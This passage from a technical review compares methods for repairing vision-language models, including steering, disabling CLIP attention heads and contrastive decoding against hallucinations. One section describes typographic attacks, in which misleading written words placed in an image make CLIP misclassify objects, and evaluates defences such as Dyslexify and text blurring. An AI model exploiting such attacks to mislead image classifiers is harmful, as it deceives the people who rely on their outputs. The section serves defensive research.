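The remaining evidence on mean-difference steering also comes from text-only models. Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, tried to make Gemma 2 write in JSON without being told to. Mean-difference steering succeeded in 97.6% of cases and the best SAE feature in 43.9%. Adding the word "JSON" to the prompt succeeded in 67.1%. SAE steering did better on mathematical reasoning. The features' names were again unreliable. One feature labelled as related to JSON never produced valid output, while another produced lowercase text in 92.2% of cases despite seeming unrelated to it.

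Defenders of SAEs reply that such results depend on selecting the right features. Prompting and mean-difference steering had beaten SAEs in text-only models on the AxBench benchmark. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) reports that choosing features by their effect on the output, rather than by the inputs that activate them, closes most of the gap. Jørgensen and Hansen used labelled text to name features and tuned each feature's strength separately. Their SAEs came close to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains few parameters, but still did worse than prompting.

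Other work on language models supports the defenders' point about selection. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that choosing the features most correlated with a behaviour is not the best way to steer. Dr. No ranks its features in a similar way, so better selection might improve its results. *Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) found that the degree to which similar features crowd a feature's direction partly predicts how strongly that feature must be steered. Using this measure could reduce the number of features to test.

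The defenders' reply weakens the case against SAEs, but selecting better features often requires labelled examples or many trial interventions. A developer with labelled examples can use them to train a probe or compute a mean difference, both of which are simpler. SAEs are more useful when nobody yet knows which property to label. For example, if FailSAE's features suggested that CLIP confuses trucks with cars because of their wheels, the developer could collect pictures with and without visible wheels to test that idea.

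Another option is to train CLIP with sparse features from the start, as *Sparse CLIP* (2026) does. The model learns these features for matching images with text, instead of only for reconstructing existing states. The paper reports that they still perform well on downstream tasks and can steer a VLM, but a developer has to train a new CLIP to get them.

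## Removing attention heads from CLIP

CLIP's image vector is a sum that includes a term for each attention head. A developer can therefore measure what a single head adds without training an SAE, and can switch the head off by replacing its term with an average. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023) developed this method in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* and used it to make CLIP less dependent on backgrounds. Other researchers have since switched off heads that respond to written words, which can mislead CLIP about what an object is. Switching off heads leaves the model's weights unchanged, unlike guiding its attention during training, which researchers have also tried on Waterbirds.

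### The image vector as a sum

The final state of CLIP's class token is the sum of its starting state and what each layer added. A matrix P projects it into the space that images share with text. Projecting a sum gives the same result as projecting each part and adding up, so the image vector u can be written as

u = P x_0 + Σ_l Σ_h Σ_i c_lhi + Σ_l P m_l

c_lhi = a_lhi P W_lh x_li

Here x_0 is the class token's starting state, and m_l is what layer l's feed-forward network adds to that state. c_lhi is the contribution of token i through head h of layer l. It depends on the attention weight a_lhi, the token's state x_li, and the matrix W_lh, which turns that state into the content the head passes on. The formula leaves out the model's normalisation steps. For any given image, these only rescale and shift the vectors, so the software can spread their effect over the terms.

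Summing the terms over all tokens gives the contribution of one head, while summing them over all heads and layers gives the contribution of one image patch, which can be displayed as a heat map.

Each head therefore contributes a share of every caption's score. Suppose a photograph shows a landbird over water, and we subtract the score for "waterbird" from the score for "landbird". Heads that respond to the bird contribute +0.05 to the difference, heads that respond to the location contribute −0.08, and everything else contributes +0.01. The total is −0.02, so CLIP labels the photograph "waterbird". If the location heads' contributions average −0.01 across images, replacing their terms with that average raises the total to +0.05, which changes the label to "landbird".

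The decomposition is exact but covers only direct contributions. An early head may add little directly to the final vector and still matter because later heads use its output. Replacing a head's term in the sum leaves these indirect effects in place.

Gandelsman and colleagues first tested which terms matter. They used openly available versions of CLIP, called OpenCLIP, in three sizes: ViT-B (the smallest), ViT-L and ViT-H (the largest). Averaging out the direct contributions of all feed-forward networks in ViT-L lowered its ImageNet accuracy only from 75.3% to 74.1%. Averaging out all attention layers except the last four also made little difference. This leaves 64 heads to examine in ViT-L.

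### Labelling heads with TextSpan

TextSpan is an algorithm that describes each head in words. It relies on the fact that a head's contribution lies in the same space as CLIP's text vectors. The researchers had ChatGPT write 3,498 short image descriptions, such as "Image with a red color" and "Photo taken in Seoul, South Korea". For each head, the algorithm then works as follows:

1. Record the head's contribution c for many images, and compute the text vector r of every description.
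2. Compute the product c · r for every image and description, and choose the description whose products vary most from image to image.
3. Remove the chosen direction from every contribution, c ← c − (c · r / ‖r‖²) r, and from the remaining text vectors in the same way.
4. Repeat with what is left until the list is long enough.

Step 3 prevents the algorithm from choosing near-duplicates. Without it, a head that responds to colour might get ten descriptions of red.

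Sixty descriptions per head preserve most of the information that CLIP uses. The researchers kept only the part of each head's contribution that its descriptions span and averaged out everything else, and ViT-L still reached 72.8% accuracy on ImageNet. Descriptions from ChatGPT worked better than common English words or random directions.

Some lists have an obvious theme, such as letters, shapes, colours, numbers of objects or places. Others are harder to interpret. The first three descriptions for one head in layer 22 are "An image with dogs", "Joyful toddlers" and "Serene waterfront scene". TextSpan returns a list even for a head without a coherent role, and a person has to decide what the list means.

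### Switching off location heads on Waterbirds

In Waterbirds, the background is a spurious cue for the type of bird. CLIP tends to mistake a landbird over water for a waterbird, and vice versa. Gandelsman and colleagues read the TextSpan lists, marked the heads that seemed to respond to locations, and replaced their contributions with averages. As a control, they switched off ten random heads, repeated this five times, and reported the best result. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

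| Model | No change | Random heads off (best of five) | Location heads off |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 45.6% | 52.3% | 57.5% |
| ViT-L | 47.7% | 57.7% | 72.9% |
| ViT-H | 37.2% | 37.0% | 43.3% |

In ViT-L, accuracy on the four groups changed largely as the diagnosis predicts. It rose from 47.7% to 72.9% on landbirds over water and from 66.2% to 77.8% on waterbirds on land, and changed by at most one percentage point on the two groups with matching backgrounds. In ViT-H, accuracy on waterbirds over water fell from 69.8% to 62.3%, and CLIP still misclassified most waterbirds on land.

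Reporting the best of five random draws makes the control stricter, which strengthens the result for ViT-L. In ViT-B, however, removing the best random set of heads gave more than half the gain from removing the location heads. The random heads also may not have matched the location heads in number or layer. If many of them came from early layers, where direct contributions hardly matter, the control was too weak.

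Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024), in *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*, extended the method to image models without a text encoder. They trained a linear map for each component (an attention head or a feed-forward network) so that the mapped contributions added up to CLIP's vector for the same image, which let them use CLIP's text encoder to describe the contributions. They scored how closely each component's contribution followed the whole image vector along directions such as "sea", "forest" and "city", rather than giving each component a single role. They then switched off the ten components with high scores for location relative to their scores for birds.

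| Model | Worst-group accuracy before | After |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ViT-B) | 50.7% | 74.4% |
| DeiT | 73.3% | 81.5% |
| MaxViT | 77.7% | 81.4% |
| DINO | 80.0% | 91.1% |
| Swin | 83.4% | 87.1% |
| DINOv2 | 96.7% | 97.8% |

Average accuracy also rose in every model. The figures for CLIP can't be compared with the earlier ones, because Balasubramanian and colleagues rebuilt the dataset to exclude background photographs that already contained birds. The table compares each model only with its unmodified version, so it doesn't show how much of the gain would have come from removing random components. In several of these models, many components responded to the same property, which makes it less plausible that a property belongs to one head.

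### Finding the heads from CLIP's mistakes

In *Debiasing CLIP*, Yeo, Mao and colleagues (2025) identified heads by comparing right and wrong answers instead of reading text lists. Their method, Locate-Then-Correct, uses only images whose background conflicts with the bird. For each image, it records which head contributes most to the decision. If a head is the top contributor in 40% of the wrong answers but only 10% of the right ones, the method treats it as carrying the background's influence. It treats heads with the opposite pattern as bird heads.

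The method then makes two changes. It replaces the contributions of the background heads with averages, and it strengthens the bird heads along text directions. GPT-4o lists visual differences between waterbirds and landbirds, and the text vectors of each pair of features give a direction d. Each bird head's contribution c becomes

c + d (c · d) / (d · d)

This doubles the part of c that lies along d. The next table separates the two steps and gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds.

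| Change | ViT-B | ViT-L | ViT-H |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.7% | 44.5% | 50.3% |
| Location heads off, chosen with TextSpan | 62.3% | 61.8% | 58.7% |
| Background heads off | 62.5% | 51.8% | 60.5% |
| Bird heads strengthened | 67.3% | 72.9% | 69.7% |
| Both steps | 73.3% | 74.6% | 71.3% |
| Both steps on random heads | 36.9% | 15.2% | 43.1% |
| Same text directions, whole image vector | 45.6% | 45.2% | 42.8% |
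| Ortho-Cali (no head analysis) | 68.1% | 73.3% | 18.1% |

Most of the gain came from strengthening the bird heads. In ViT-L, strengthening the bird heads alone raised accuracy by 28.4 points, while switching off the only background head the method found raised it by 7.3.

The poor results with random heads are weak evidence about removal, because the control applied both steps together. Strengthening the wrong heads could greatly reduce accuracy even if switching off random heads did no harm. A better control used the same text directions to change the whole image vector. Accuracy hardly rose in ViT-L and fell in the other two models, so this step needed to be restricted to selected heads.

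Ortho-Cali needs no knowledge of CLIP's internals. It adjusts the text vectors so that captions differing only in the background become more alike. In ViT-L, its worst-group accuracy came within 1.3 points of the full method's, a smaller gap than the standard deviation of 2.9 points that Yeo and colleagues found when they changed the list of text features. But its average accuracy was lower (78.6% against 84.1%), and in ViT-H it failed badly. Head analysis was therefore unnecessary for improving accuracy on ViT-L's worst group, but it worked more reliably across models.

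When Yeo and colleagues ran the TextSpan repair on ViT-L, it reached 61.8%, compared with the 72.9% that Gandelsman and colleagues reported. One possible reason is that Yeo and colleagues' unmodified model started about three points lower. Another is that different people mark different heads when they read the same lists.

The two ways of choosing heads may also select heads that encode different information. Switching off the heads that best identified the background sharply reduced CLIP's ability to classify backgrounds. Switching off the heads to which Locate-Then-Correct attributed the errors reduced it much less. Yeo and colleagues conclude that the second group encodes the link between background and bird type instead of the background itself. Those heads would be a better target for repair, because CLIP could still recognise the scene without them.

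The repair transferred poorly to CounterAnimal, which contains photographs of animals in unusual surroundings, such as a polar bear on grass. Switching off the background heads from Waterbirds raised ViT-L's accuracy only from 66.1% to 66.3%, and switching off the TextSpan location heads lowered it to 62.5%. Surroundings often help to identify an animal, so removing location information also removes useful cues.

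On pictures of people at work, the full method cut the gap in ViT-B's accuracy between images of men and women from 74.0 to 10.0 points, averaged over the ten occupations with the largest gaps. Applying it to random heads achieved about two thirds of that reduction, cutting the gap to 30.5 points. These results are hard to interpret without overall accuracy, because a model that did equally badly on both groups would also have a small gap.

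### Heads that respond to written words

CLIP can misclassify an object because of a word next to it. If someone writes "pot" on a note and sticks it on a melon, CLIP may classify the melon as a pot. Such typographic attacks are a risk wherever other people can place text in an image. Added text lowered one skin-lesion model's accuracy at detecting melanoma from 84.1% to 62.1%.

Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, looked for the heads responsible. Linear probes on the class token could hardly identify the added word in early layers, but their accuracy rose steeply in the second half of the network and exceeded 99% at the end. The researchers then put text at the bottom of 10,000 photographs and scored each head by the share of the class token's attention to the image that fell on the text:

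T = (attention to text patches) / (attention to all patches)

Dyslexify goes through the heads from the highest score down and tests each one:

1. It switches the head off, in addition to those already chosen, and measures accuracy on ImageNet-100 (a 100-class subset of ImageNet) with and without misleading words.
2. If accuracy on the images with misleading words doesn't improve, it puts the head back and moves on.
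3. If accuracy does improve, it keeps the head off, unless ordinary accuracy would be a full point or more below that of the original model. In that case it stops.
4. It also stops after ten unsuccessful heads in a row.

Switching a head off here means setting its contribution to the class token to zero. Dyslexify switched off 8 of the 144 heads in ViT-B and 24 to 29 in the larger models.

A separate experiment supports the causal role of these heads. When the researchers moved the heads' attention from the image to the class token itself, the misleading word had less influence. Moving it towards the image made the attacks more effective.

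The following table shows accuracy on ImageNet-100 images with misleading words, and on a test where the model reads words in photographs by choosing from a short list of options. The blurring method runs text-detection software on each image and blurs any text it finds.

| Model | Attacked, no change | Attacked, Dyslexify | Attacked, text blurred | Reading, before | Reading, after Dyslexify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
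| ViT-B | 46.9% | 66.8% | 68.5% | 55.5% | 25.0% |
| ViT-L | 51.9% | 72.2% | 75.1% | 65.8% | 35.5% |
| ViT-H | 54.1% | 75.3% | 80.0% | 63.5% | 51.3% |
| ViT-G | 46.7% | 68.8% | 79.6% | 65.1% | 51.4% |
| ViT-bigG | 61.9% | 78.6% | 80.8% | 74.8% | 54.5% |

Dyslexify recovered 17 to 22 points of accuracy under attack, and accuracy on ordinary ImageNet-100 images fell by less than one point. It also helped on photographs of objects with real notes attached, where ViT-L improved by 10 to 17 points on three datasets. In the melanoma test, accuracy under attack recovered to 81.4%.

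Removing the heads also made the models much worse at reading text, by up to 30 points in the smaller models. Hufe and colleagues therefore recommend the modified models only where text in images is more of a threat than a help. They would be poorly suited to a product search that relies on labels.

Blurring beat Dyslexify in all five models and left ordinary accuracy almost unchanged. It needs no analysis of CLIP and can be turned off for tasks that require reading. However, it requires running text detection on every image, while switching off heads adds no computation. The comparison also used only words added by computer, and handwriting on a crumpled note may be harder to detect.

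Defense-Prefix, another alternative, uses attacked images to learn an extra token for CLIP's captions. In ViT-L, it did better than Dyslexify on one set of photographed notes (82.8% against 60.6%) and worse on two others (62.2% against 71.0%, and 71.8% against 76.4%). A developer could thus get a defence of similar strength without analysing attention heads.

### Finding text heads without labels

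Dyslexify needs images with known classes to test each head. In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) also object that high attention to a patch of text doesn't show what the head passes on. They therefore analyse each head's output with a sparse dictionary, which is similar to an SAE and has features that each belong to a single head.

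The method gives each feature a "clarity score", which is the average cosine similarity between the CLIP vectors of the images that activate it most. A feature for Siamese cats has a high score because the images resemble one another. A feature for printed words is active for book covers, watermarks and product labels that otherwise have little in common, so its score is low. The method averages the scores of each head's features and selects heads whose average is more than one standard deviation below the mean for their layer. In those heads, it makes the class token attend only to itself and not to the image.

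The researchers also tested a gate that suppresses a head only when its output is unusually large compared with its output on images without text. The results below are averages over five sizes of CLIP. RTA-100, Disentangling and PAINT are the three sets of photographs with misleading text.

| Method | Ordinary images | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 81.5% | 55.1% | 45.6% | 55.1% |
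| Defense-Prefix | 81.4% | 63.6% | 67.8% | 67.8% |
| Dyslexify | 81.3% | 66.1% | 63.7% | 70.9% |
| Clarity score | 80.5% | 69.9% | 82.4% | 70.9% |
| Clarity score with gate | 81.4% | 67.7% | 76.8% | 68.4% |

The clarity score did clearly better than Dyslexify on Disentangling and slightly better on RTA-100. The two tied on PAINT, but this is weak evidence because that set has only 110 images. Hufe and colleagues used more data and reported higher figures for Dyslexify (70.7% on Disentangling and 72.2% on PAINT), so the clarity score's lead is partly due to this comparison using less data.

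Liu and colleagues ran the most thorough random control of these studies, and their results show that the choice of heads matters for this repair. For each model, they drew 20 random sets of heads from the same late layers as the selected heads, with the same number of heads in each set. On 5,000 images with text added by an image editor, removing the selected heads improved accuracy by 12.8 to 23.3 points. Removing random sets changed accuracy by an average of −5.1 to +7.9 points, depending on the model, and reduced accuracy on ordinary images much more. Removing the selected heads worked better than removing even the best of the 20 random sets in every model, although by only 0.2 points in the largest.

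Ranking the heads works almost as well without the sparse dictionary. To check their rankings, the researchers switched off late-layer heads one at a time and measured the effect on attacked images. The clarity ranking had a correlation of 0.71 with these effects in ViT-B and 0.40 in ViT-H. A simpler ranking, which used gradients instead of the dictionary to estimate how much of a head's output came from the text patches, had correlations of 0.65 and 0.40. It requires images with added text, but these are easy to make from unlabelled photographs.

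Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their repair makes the model worse at reading legitimate text, but they don't measure how much worse. Dyslexify's results suggest that the loss could be large, since both methods suppress heads that respond to writing. The gate probably wouldn't prevent the loss, because it suppresses those heads when text is present. In ViT-B, scrambled letters produced nearly the same ranking of heads as real words, which suggests that the heads respond to the look of writing and so couldn't distinguish a misleading note from a useful label.

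The benefit also shrinks in generative VLMs. Their language models usually receive the image's patch tokens, which can carry the text even if the class token doesn't. Liu and colleagues analysed the image encoders of three such model families and set the output of the selected heads to zero. On multiple-choice questions about images with misleading text, Qwen3-VL-8B improved by about two points, and the InternVL3.5 models hardly changed. Gemma 3 12B improved from 50.7% to 51.7% on the easiest attacks, but zeroing one random set of heads gave 51.8%. On the hardest attacks, zeroing the selected heads worked slightly better than zeroing the random ones (46.9% against 46.0%). These results give developers of generative VLMs little reason to analyse heads.

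### Choosing heads by trial

A developer can also skip the explanation and test which heads CLIP performs better without. In *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this for retrieval, where CLIP has to find the image that matches a caption. They suppressed each of the 144 heads in a Chinese version of CLIP one at a time by reducing its attention to image tokens to a tenth and rescaling the rest. They measured recall, the share of captions whose image appears among the top results, averaged over the top 1, 5 and 10. The largest gain from suppressing a single head was from 79.9% to 81.1%.

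The gain of 1.2 points is probably somewhat overestimated, because this head was the best of 144 on the same validation images. But suppressing all the heads whose individual suppression had helped also raised recall on separate test images, from 81.1% to 82.6%.

To find larger combinations of heads to suppress, the researchers used a genetic algorithm. It starts with random lists of heads, keeps those that best separate matching from non-matching images, and recombines and alters them for up to 100 rounds. Using 1,000 image-caption pairs from the photo collection MS COCO, the algorithm raised ViT-B's recall on COCO test images from 58.9% to 61.5%. On Flickr30k, another photo collection, recall rose from 83.0% to 84.9%. The largest gain Lin and colleagues report on any retrieval task is 11.1%.

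The search needed no description of what any head does, so the developer could not tell from it what would be lost. On another benchmark, the share of captions for which CLIP's first choice was right rose from 74.8% to 77.4% for natural images but fell from 17.1% to 14.6% for other kinds of image. A TextSpan list might have shown the developer, for example, that a suppressed head responds to drawings or lettering.

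None of these studies compares heads chosen by trial with heads chosen by explanation on the same failure. Dyslexify combines the two methods by testing heads in an order set by their attention scores and using measured accuracy to select which ones stay off. Testing the same heads in random order would show how much the scores help. In ViT-B, testing all 144 heads individually is practical, so the scores may save only computing time.

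### What a developer must know about the cue

A developer using TextSpan has to know that the background misleads CLIP before looking for location heads. TextSpan's lists alone don't show which property is spurious, because a location head that causes errors on Waterbirds is useful for sorting holiday photographs. Balasubramanian and colleagues' scoring needs the same knowledge as a word list, and Ortho-Cali needs it as captions.

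Locate-Then-Correct doesn't require naming each head's role, but it needs images labelled with both bird type and background. In a variant, CLIP predicted the backgrounds itself. This worked just as well in ViT-L (75.5%) but much less well in ViT-B (61.8%, against 73.3% with labelled backgrounds), and someone still has to list the possible backgrounds. For typographic attacks, the clarity score removes the need for class labels, but the developer must still know that text is the problem and decide to remove the heads that respond to it.

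Choosing heads by trial requires validation images on which relying on the cue leads to errors, but it doesn't require a theory about the cue. Without such images, the search can make the problem worse. In the original Waterbirds training set, most waterbirds appear over water, so a head that responds to water helps CLIP get the right answer. A search for the highest average accuracy on those images would tend to keep that head.

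## Changing how a model generates text to reduce hallucinated objects

The repairs to CLIP change a single image vector. A generative VLM writes its answer one word at a time, so a developer can also intervene at each word, again without retraining. Many such methods aim to reduce hallucinated objects, based on the diagnosis that the image has too little influence on the next word. The language prior may outweigh the image, as it may for some of the blue bananas, or the model may attend to the wrong parts of its input.

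There is some evidence for the first version. In *BTS*, Shin (2026) ran LLaVA-1.5-7B on POPE questions with and without the image. The less the image raised the probability of the model's answer, the more likely the answer was to be wrong (AUC of 0.78 to 0.81). Shin also scored the words in 50 captions from 0 to 1, with high scores for words that were likely even without the image and whose prediction the image hardly changed. The average for content words rose from 0.34 in the first 25 tokens to 0.52 after the first 50. Later words thus depend less on the image, but they aren't necessarily wrong, since the preceding text also makes many correct words easier to guess.

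*BOS Summary* (Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues, 2026) describes the second version as attention drift. As the answer grows, the model's attention shifts from the image and the question to the words it has already written.

### How contrastive decoding works

Contrastive decoding tries to subtract the language prior from the logits. At each word, it works as follows:

1. Run the model normally and record the logit z(w) of every word w.
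2. Run it again with an input that should make it rely more on the prior, and record the logits z′(w).
3. Add the difference between the two runs, multiplied by a strength α, to the original logits.
4. Discard words that the normal run considers implausible, and choose from the rest.

The corrected logit is

z_cd(w) = (1 + α) z(w) − α z′(w) = z(w) + α (z(w) − z′(w))

The methods differ mainly in the second run. *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding* (Leng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced visual contrastive decoding (VCD), which uses a noisy copy of the image in the second run. Instruction contrastive decoding (ICD) instead adds a misleading instruction to that run, such as telling the model that it is a confused object detector. Self-introspective decoding (SID) runs the model with only the image tokens that seem least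 informative.

Suppose a photograph shows a plate, a knife and a spoon, and the caption so far reads "a plate with a knife and a". With α = 1, the logits might be:

| Word | Normal run | Noisy image | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| spoon | 10 | 7 | 13 |
| fork | 11 | 10 | 12 |

Noise lowers the logit for "spoon" by 3 but the logit for "fork" by only 1, because "fork" depended mostly on the preceding words. The correction therefore moves "spoon" from 1 behind "fork" to 1 ahead. If noise had instead lowered "spoon" by 1 and "fork" by 3, the corrected logits would be 11 for "spoon" and 14 for "fork", making the hallucination more likely. Contrastive decoding therefore helps only if the second run lowers the real object's logit more than the hallucinated one's.

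Step 4 is necessary because subtraction can promote absurd words. A word with a logit of 2 in the normal run and −10 in the noisy run would get a corrected logit of 14 and beat both "spoon" and "fork". The plausibility constraint prevents this by keeping only words with

p(w) ≥ β · (probability of the most likely word)

where p comes from the normal run. With the usual β of 0.1 and a top probability of 0.6, the software discards every word below 0.06. This also changes how the model writes. Many experiments use sampling, which draws each word at random in proportion to its probability, so unlikely words sometimes appear. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely word. Raising β moves sampling towards greedy decoding, and at β = 1 only the most likely word remains.

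### Better POPE scores without fewer hallucinations

Leng and colleagues reported higher POPE scores with VCD than with ordinary sampling. In one adversarial test, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy rose from 75.1% to 76.1%. Its recall, the share of present objects it recognised, rose from 79.2% to 88.8%, but its precision, the share of its "yes" answers that were correct, fell from 73.2% to 70.8%. The model answered "yes" more often, which added slightly more correct answers than hallucinations. For InstructBLIP, another model they tested, precision and recall both rose.

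Yin, Si and Wang (2025) argue in *The Mirage of Performance Gains* that contrastive decoding improves POPE scores through two side effects. It crudely shifts the model's answers in one direction, and its plausibility constraint makes sampling behave like greedy decoding. They built imitation methods that nudge the model towards "yes" through the prompt or the output layer, without subtracting the output of a second run. These methods achieved similar gains, so a gain on POPE is not evidence that a method has reduced hallucination.

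The choice of baseline matters as much as the method. In the adversarial setting on photographs from MS COCO, Leng and colleagues reported 79.0% for LLaVA-1.5 with sampling and 80.9% with VCD. Shin got 83.6% from the same model with greedy decoding. The question sets and software differed, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but a developer should check whether greedy decoding does better before adopting VCD.

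### Whether the correction tracks hallucination

Yin and colleagues' critique leaves open whether the correction contains useful information that the benchmark fails to isolate. Bendre, Gupta and colleagues examined this directly in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026). They ran LLaVA-1.5-7B on 9,000 POPE questions and used the logit lens to read its preference for "yes" after each layer:

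m_ℓ = z_ℓ(yes) − z_ℓ(no)

The contrastive shift Δ_ℓ is this margin in the normal run minus the margin in the second run. A positive shift pushes the answer towards "yes". The researchers considered only questions the model had answered "yes", which included about 260 hallucinations and 3,453 correct answers. A useful correction should push the hallucinations towards "no" and leave the correct answers alone. They therefore used the AUC to measure how well the shift separates the two groups.

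| Method | AUC | Mean shift, hallucinations | Mean shift, correct answers | Hallucinations pushed towards "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCD | 0.523 | +3.32 | +3.60 | 96.5% |
| ICD | 0.639 | −0.17 | −0.06 | 25.7% |
| SID | 0.691 | +1.61 | +3.11 | 79.7% |

VCD's shift was nearly the same whether or not the object was there, and the 95% confidence interval for its AUC (0.49 to 0.55) includes chance. VCD also pushed almost every hallucination further towards "yes", the wrong answer. ICD pushed hallucinations towards "no", but by very little compared with the model's median margin of 3.16. SID separated the two cases best, though it also pushed most hallucinations towards "yes".

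An insensitive test could also produce a weak result like this. To check, Bendre and colleagues constructed an artificial shift that was strongest when a probe indicated that the object was absent, and the same test gave it an AUC of about 0.89. They also added small amounts of a selective shift to each method's own shift. The smallest amount that the test could detect was 9 to 24 times smaller than the methods' average shifts, so the test would have detected a substantial selective effect.

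They then replaced each method's shift with its own average over all 9,000 questions. This constant contains no information about any particular image.

| Method | POPE accuracy | Accuracy with the average shift |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 85.5% | – |
| VCD | 85.0% | 86.5% |
| ICD | 85.0% | 84.9% |
| SID | 85.9% | 86.4% |

For VCD and SID, the constant did better than the method. The best constant reached 86.9%, although the researchers found it by trying values on the test questions. A constant can help because half of POPE's questions are about objects that are present, while LLaVA answers "yes" only 41% of the time. A small push towards "yes" therefore corrects missed objects more often than it adds hallucinations.

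SID's result is less clear than the others. SID raised the margin of correct answers by 1.5 more than the margin of hallucinations, so a stricter threshold for "yes" might improve its answers. The researchers could have tested this by tuning a constant together with SID, but they only tuned the constant on its own. Part of the 1.5 difference may reflect how confident the model already was.

### What the internal analysis added

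Most of this evidence doesn't require looking inside the model, because the AUCs in the table and the test with a constant use only the final logits of the two runs. The internal readings show whether the model had the information that a good correction would need. A linear probe could detect from layer 8 whether the object was present (AUC of 0.958), and from layer 12 whether the model would hallucinate (0.970). VCD's shift was close to zero over those layers. It peaked at layer 19, and later layers undid about four fifths of it.

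Whether an answer was a hallucination explained less than 1% of the variation in VCD's shift at every layer, and less than 3% for the other two methods, so the subtraction didn't use the information about hallucination that was in the model. This is stronger evidence against VCD than the difference in depth, which is inconclusive on its own because, as Bendre and colleagues acknowledge, a shift that appears in a late layer can still use information from earlier layers.

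The proposed explanation is that the second run also detects the object, so the subtraction cancels the useful signal. This is convincing for ICD, which leaves the image intact. Its second run separated present from absent objects with an AUC of 0.940. The explanation is weaker for VCD, where noise reduced the AUC to 0.777, leaving a difference that the subtraction could have used.

Internal analysis gave developers a reason to reject a fix here. Measuring VCD's correction showed that it didn't work as described, although the diagnosis that the prior outweighs the image sounded plausible and the benchmark scores seemed to confirm that subtracting the prior worked. The probes also suggest a possible alternative, which is to make "yes" less likely only when a probe finds the object missing. Bendre and colleagues used such a shift only to calibrate their test, so it is unknown how much it would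 improve the answers. The layer-by-layer results cover only one fairly old model and one benchmark.

### Captions, greedy decoding and random noise

The model can hallucinate at any word in a caption, and the choice between sampling and greedy decoding matters more. Bendre and colleagues compared the methods on 500 photographs and added a control that samples with the plausibility constraint but without the contrastive term. The table gives CHAIR_s in percent, at β = 0.1.

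| Method | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| VCD | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| SID | 51.8 | 29.6 | 33.2 |
| Sampling with the constraint only | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
| Greedy decoding | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

The constraint alone produced most of greedy decoding's advantage in Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3, and about half of it in LLaVA. Adding a contrastive term to the constraint made the result worse in five of six comparisons. In the sixth, SID on LLaVA, the term improved the result by 1.6 points, which is within the sampling error for 500 captions.

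On a separate set of questions, the constraint made LLaVA's answers share more words with greedy ones. The overlap rose from 0.34 without the constraint to 0.41 at β = 0.1 and 0.97 at β = 1. The increase at β = 0.1, the usual setting, is modest, so the CHAIR results are better evidence that the constraint matters.

Next, they replaced the contrastive term with random numbers of similar size but kept the constraint. With noise matched to VCD, LLaVA's CHAIR_s was 51.4, compared with 57.2 for VCD itself. With noise matched to SID, it was 51.5, compared with 51.8 for SID. This test applies the steering control from the start of the report to logits, and neither method passed it. On LLaVA, the only model tested, these methods' CHAIR scores therefore did not depend on information from the second run.

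The contrastive methods did worse than plain greedy decoding, but they used sampling, so these results don't show the effect of adding contrast to greedy decoding. Shin tested this on 500 photographs. Greedy decoding alone gave LLaVA-1.5-7B a CHAIR_s of 51.4%, and adding contrast with a noisy image gave 52.6%. Contrast with the image removed gave 54.8% and also significantly increased CHAIR_i, even though it made the captions 16% shorter.

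### The case for better contrasts

Defenders of contrastive decoding can reply that these results reject particular second runs, not the idea of subtracting one. In the spoon example, contrast helps if "spoon" gains more than "fork", even if both logits rise. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONCOR*, built a benchmark on this principle. They took 2,000 photographs, listed real and absent objects as answer options for each, and measured

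(average change for real objects) − (average change for absent objects)

Both averages come from the same point in the text, before the plausibility constraint applies. The measure therefore excludes the effects of greedy decoding and of a general preference for "yes". Some methods consistently favoured the real objects, while others made stronger corrections but also more errors. This helps explain why increasing α improves some methods and harms others.

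This distinction weakens Bendre and colleagues' objection that most methods moved real and hallucinated words in the same direction, because the relative change is what matters. They based the objection on counts of how often a method raised or lowered hallucinated words. Among the ten most likely words at each step, SID raised real objects by an average of 1.08 in InternVL3 and hallucinated ones by 0.43. It also favoured real objects in the other two models, while VCD and ICD did not consistently favour them.

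The *CONCOR* experiments also include a method that improved both kinds of answer on a yes-or-no test. AvisC, which manipulates the image tokens in the second run, raised the share of present objects that the model recognised from 74.4% to 76.0% and lowered the share of absent objects for which the model answered "yes" from 8.1% to 7.0%. SID increased both shares, so it led to more hallucinations than AvisC, but its overall accuracy was slightly higher (84.7% against 84.5%).

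More descriptive captions may also hide the benefit of a correction. All five methods in one test made captions more descriptive, and Chen and colleagues found that descriptive text can itself lead to hallucinations. When they gave a model an opening with extra adjectives but no extra objects, CHAIR_s rose from 20.0% to 31.7% at the same length. A method could therefore correct object words and still produce worse captions. Those captions would then be weaker evidence against the theory, but the method still wouldn't help a developer who needs accurate captions.

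Shin's results with the image removed are the best evidence here for a gain beyond greedy decoding. Removing the image measures the model's prior more directly than adding noise. In POPE's adversarial setting, the version without the image raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy from 83.6% to 84.5%, correcting 38 answers and making 16 correct ones wrong. Missed objects and hallucinations both became slightly less common, which a constant push towards "yes" couldn't achieve. The noisy-image version lowered accuracy to 80.7%, though Shin used a different noise level from the original VCD.

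The gain didn't carry over well. In LLaVA-NeXT, another model in the same family, all 69 changed answers went from "no" to "yes", and hallucinations increased. Even where the method worked, it fixed a net 22 of 2,400 answers.

### Shifting attention towards the image

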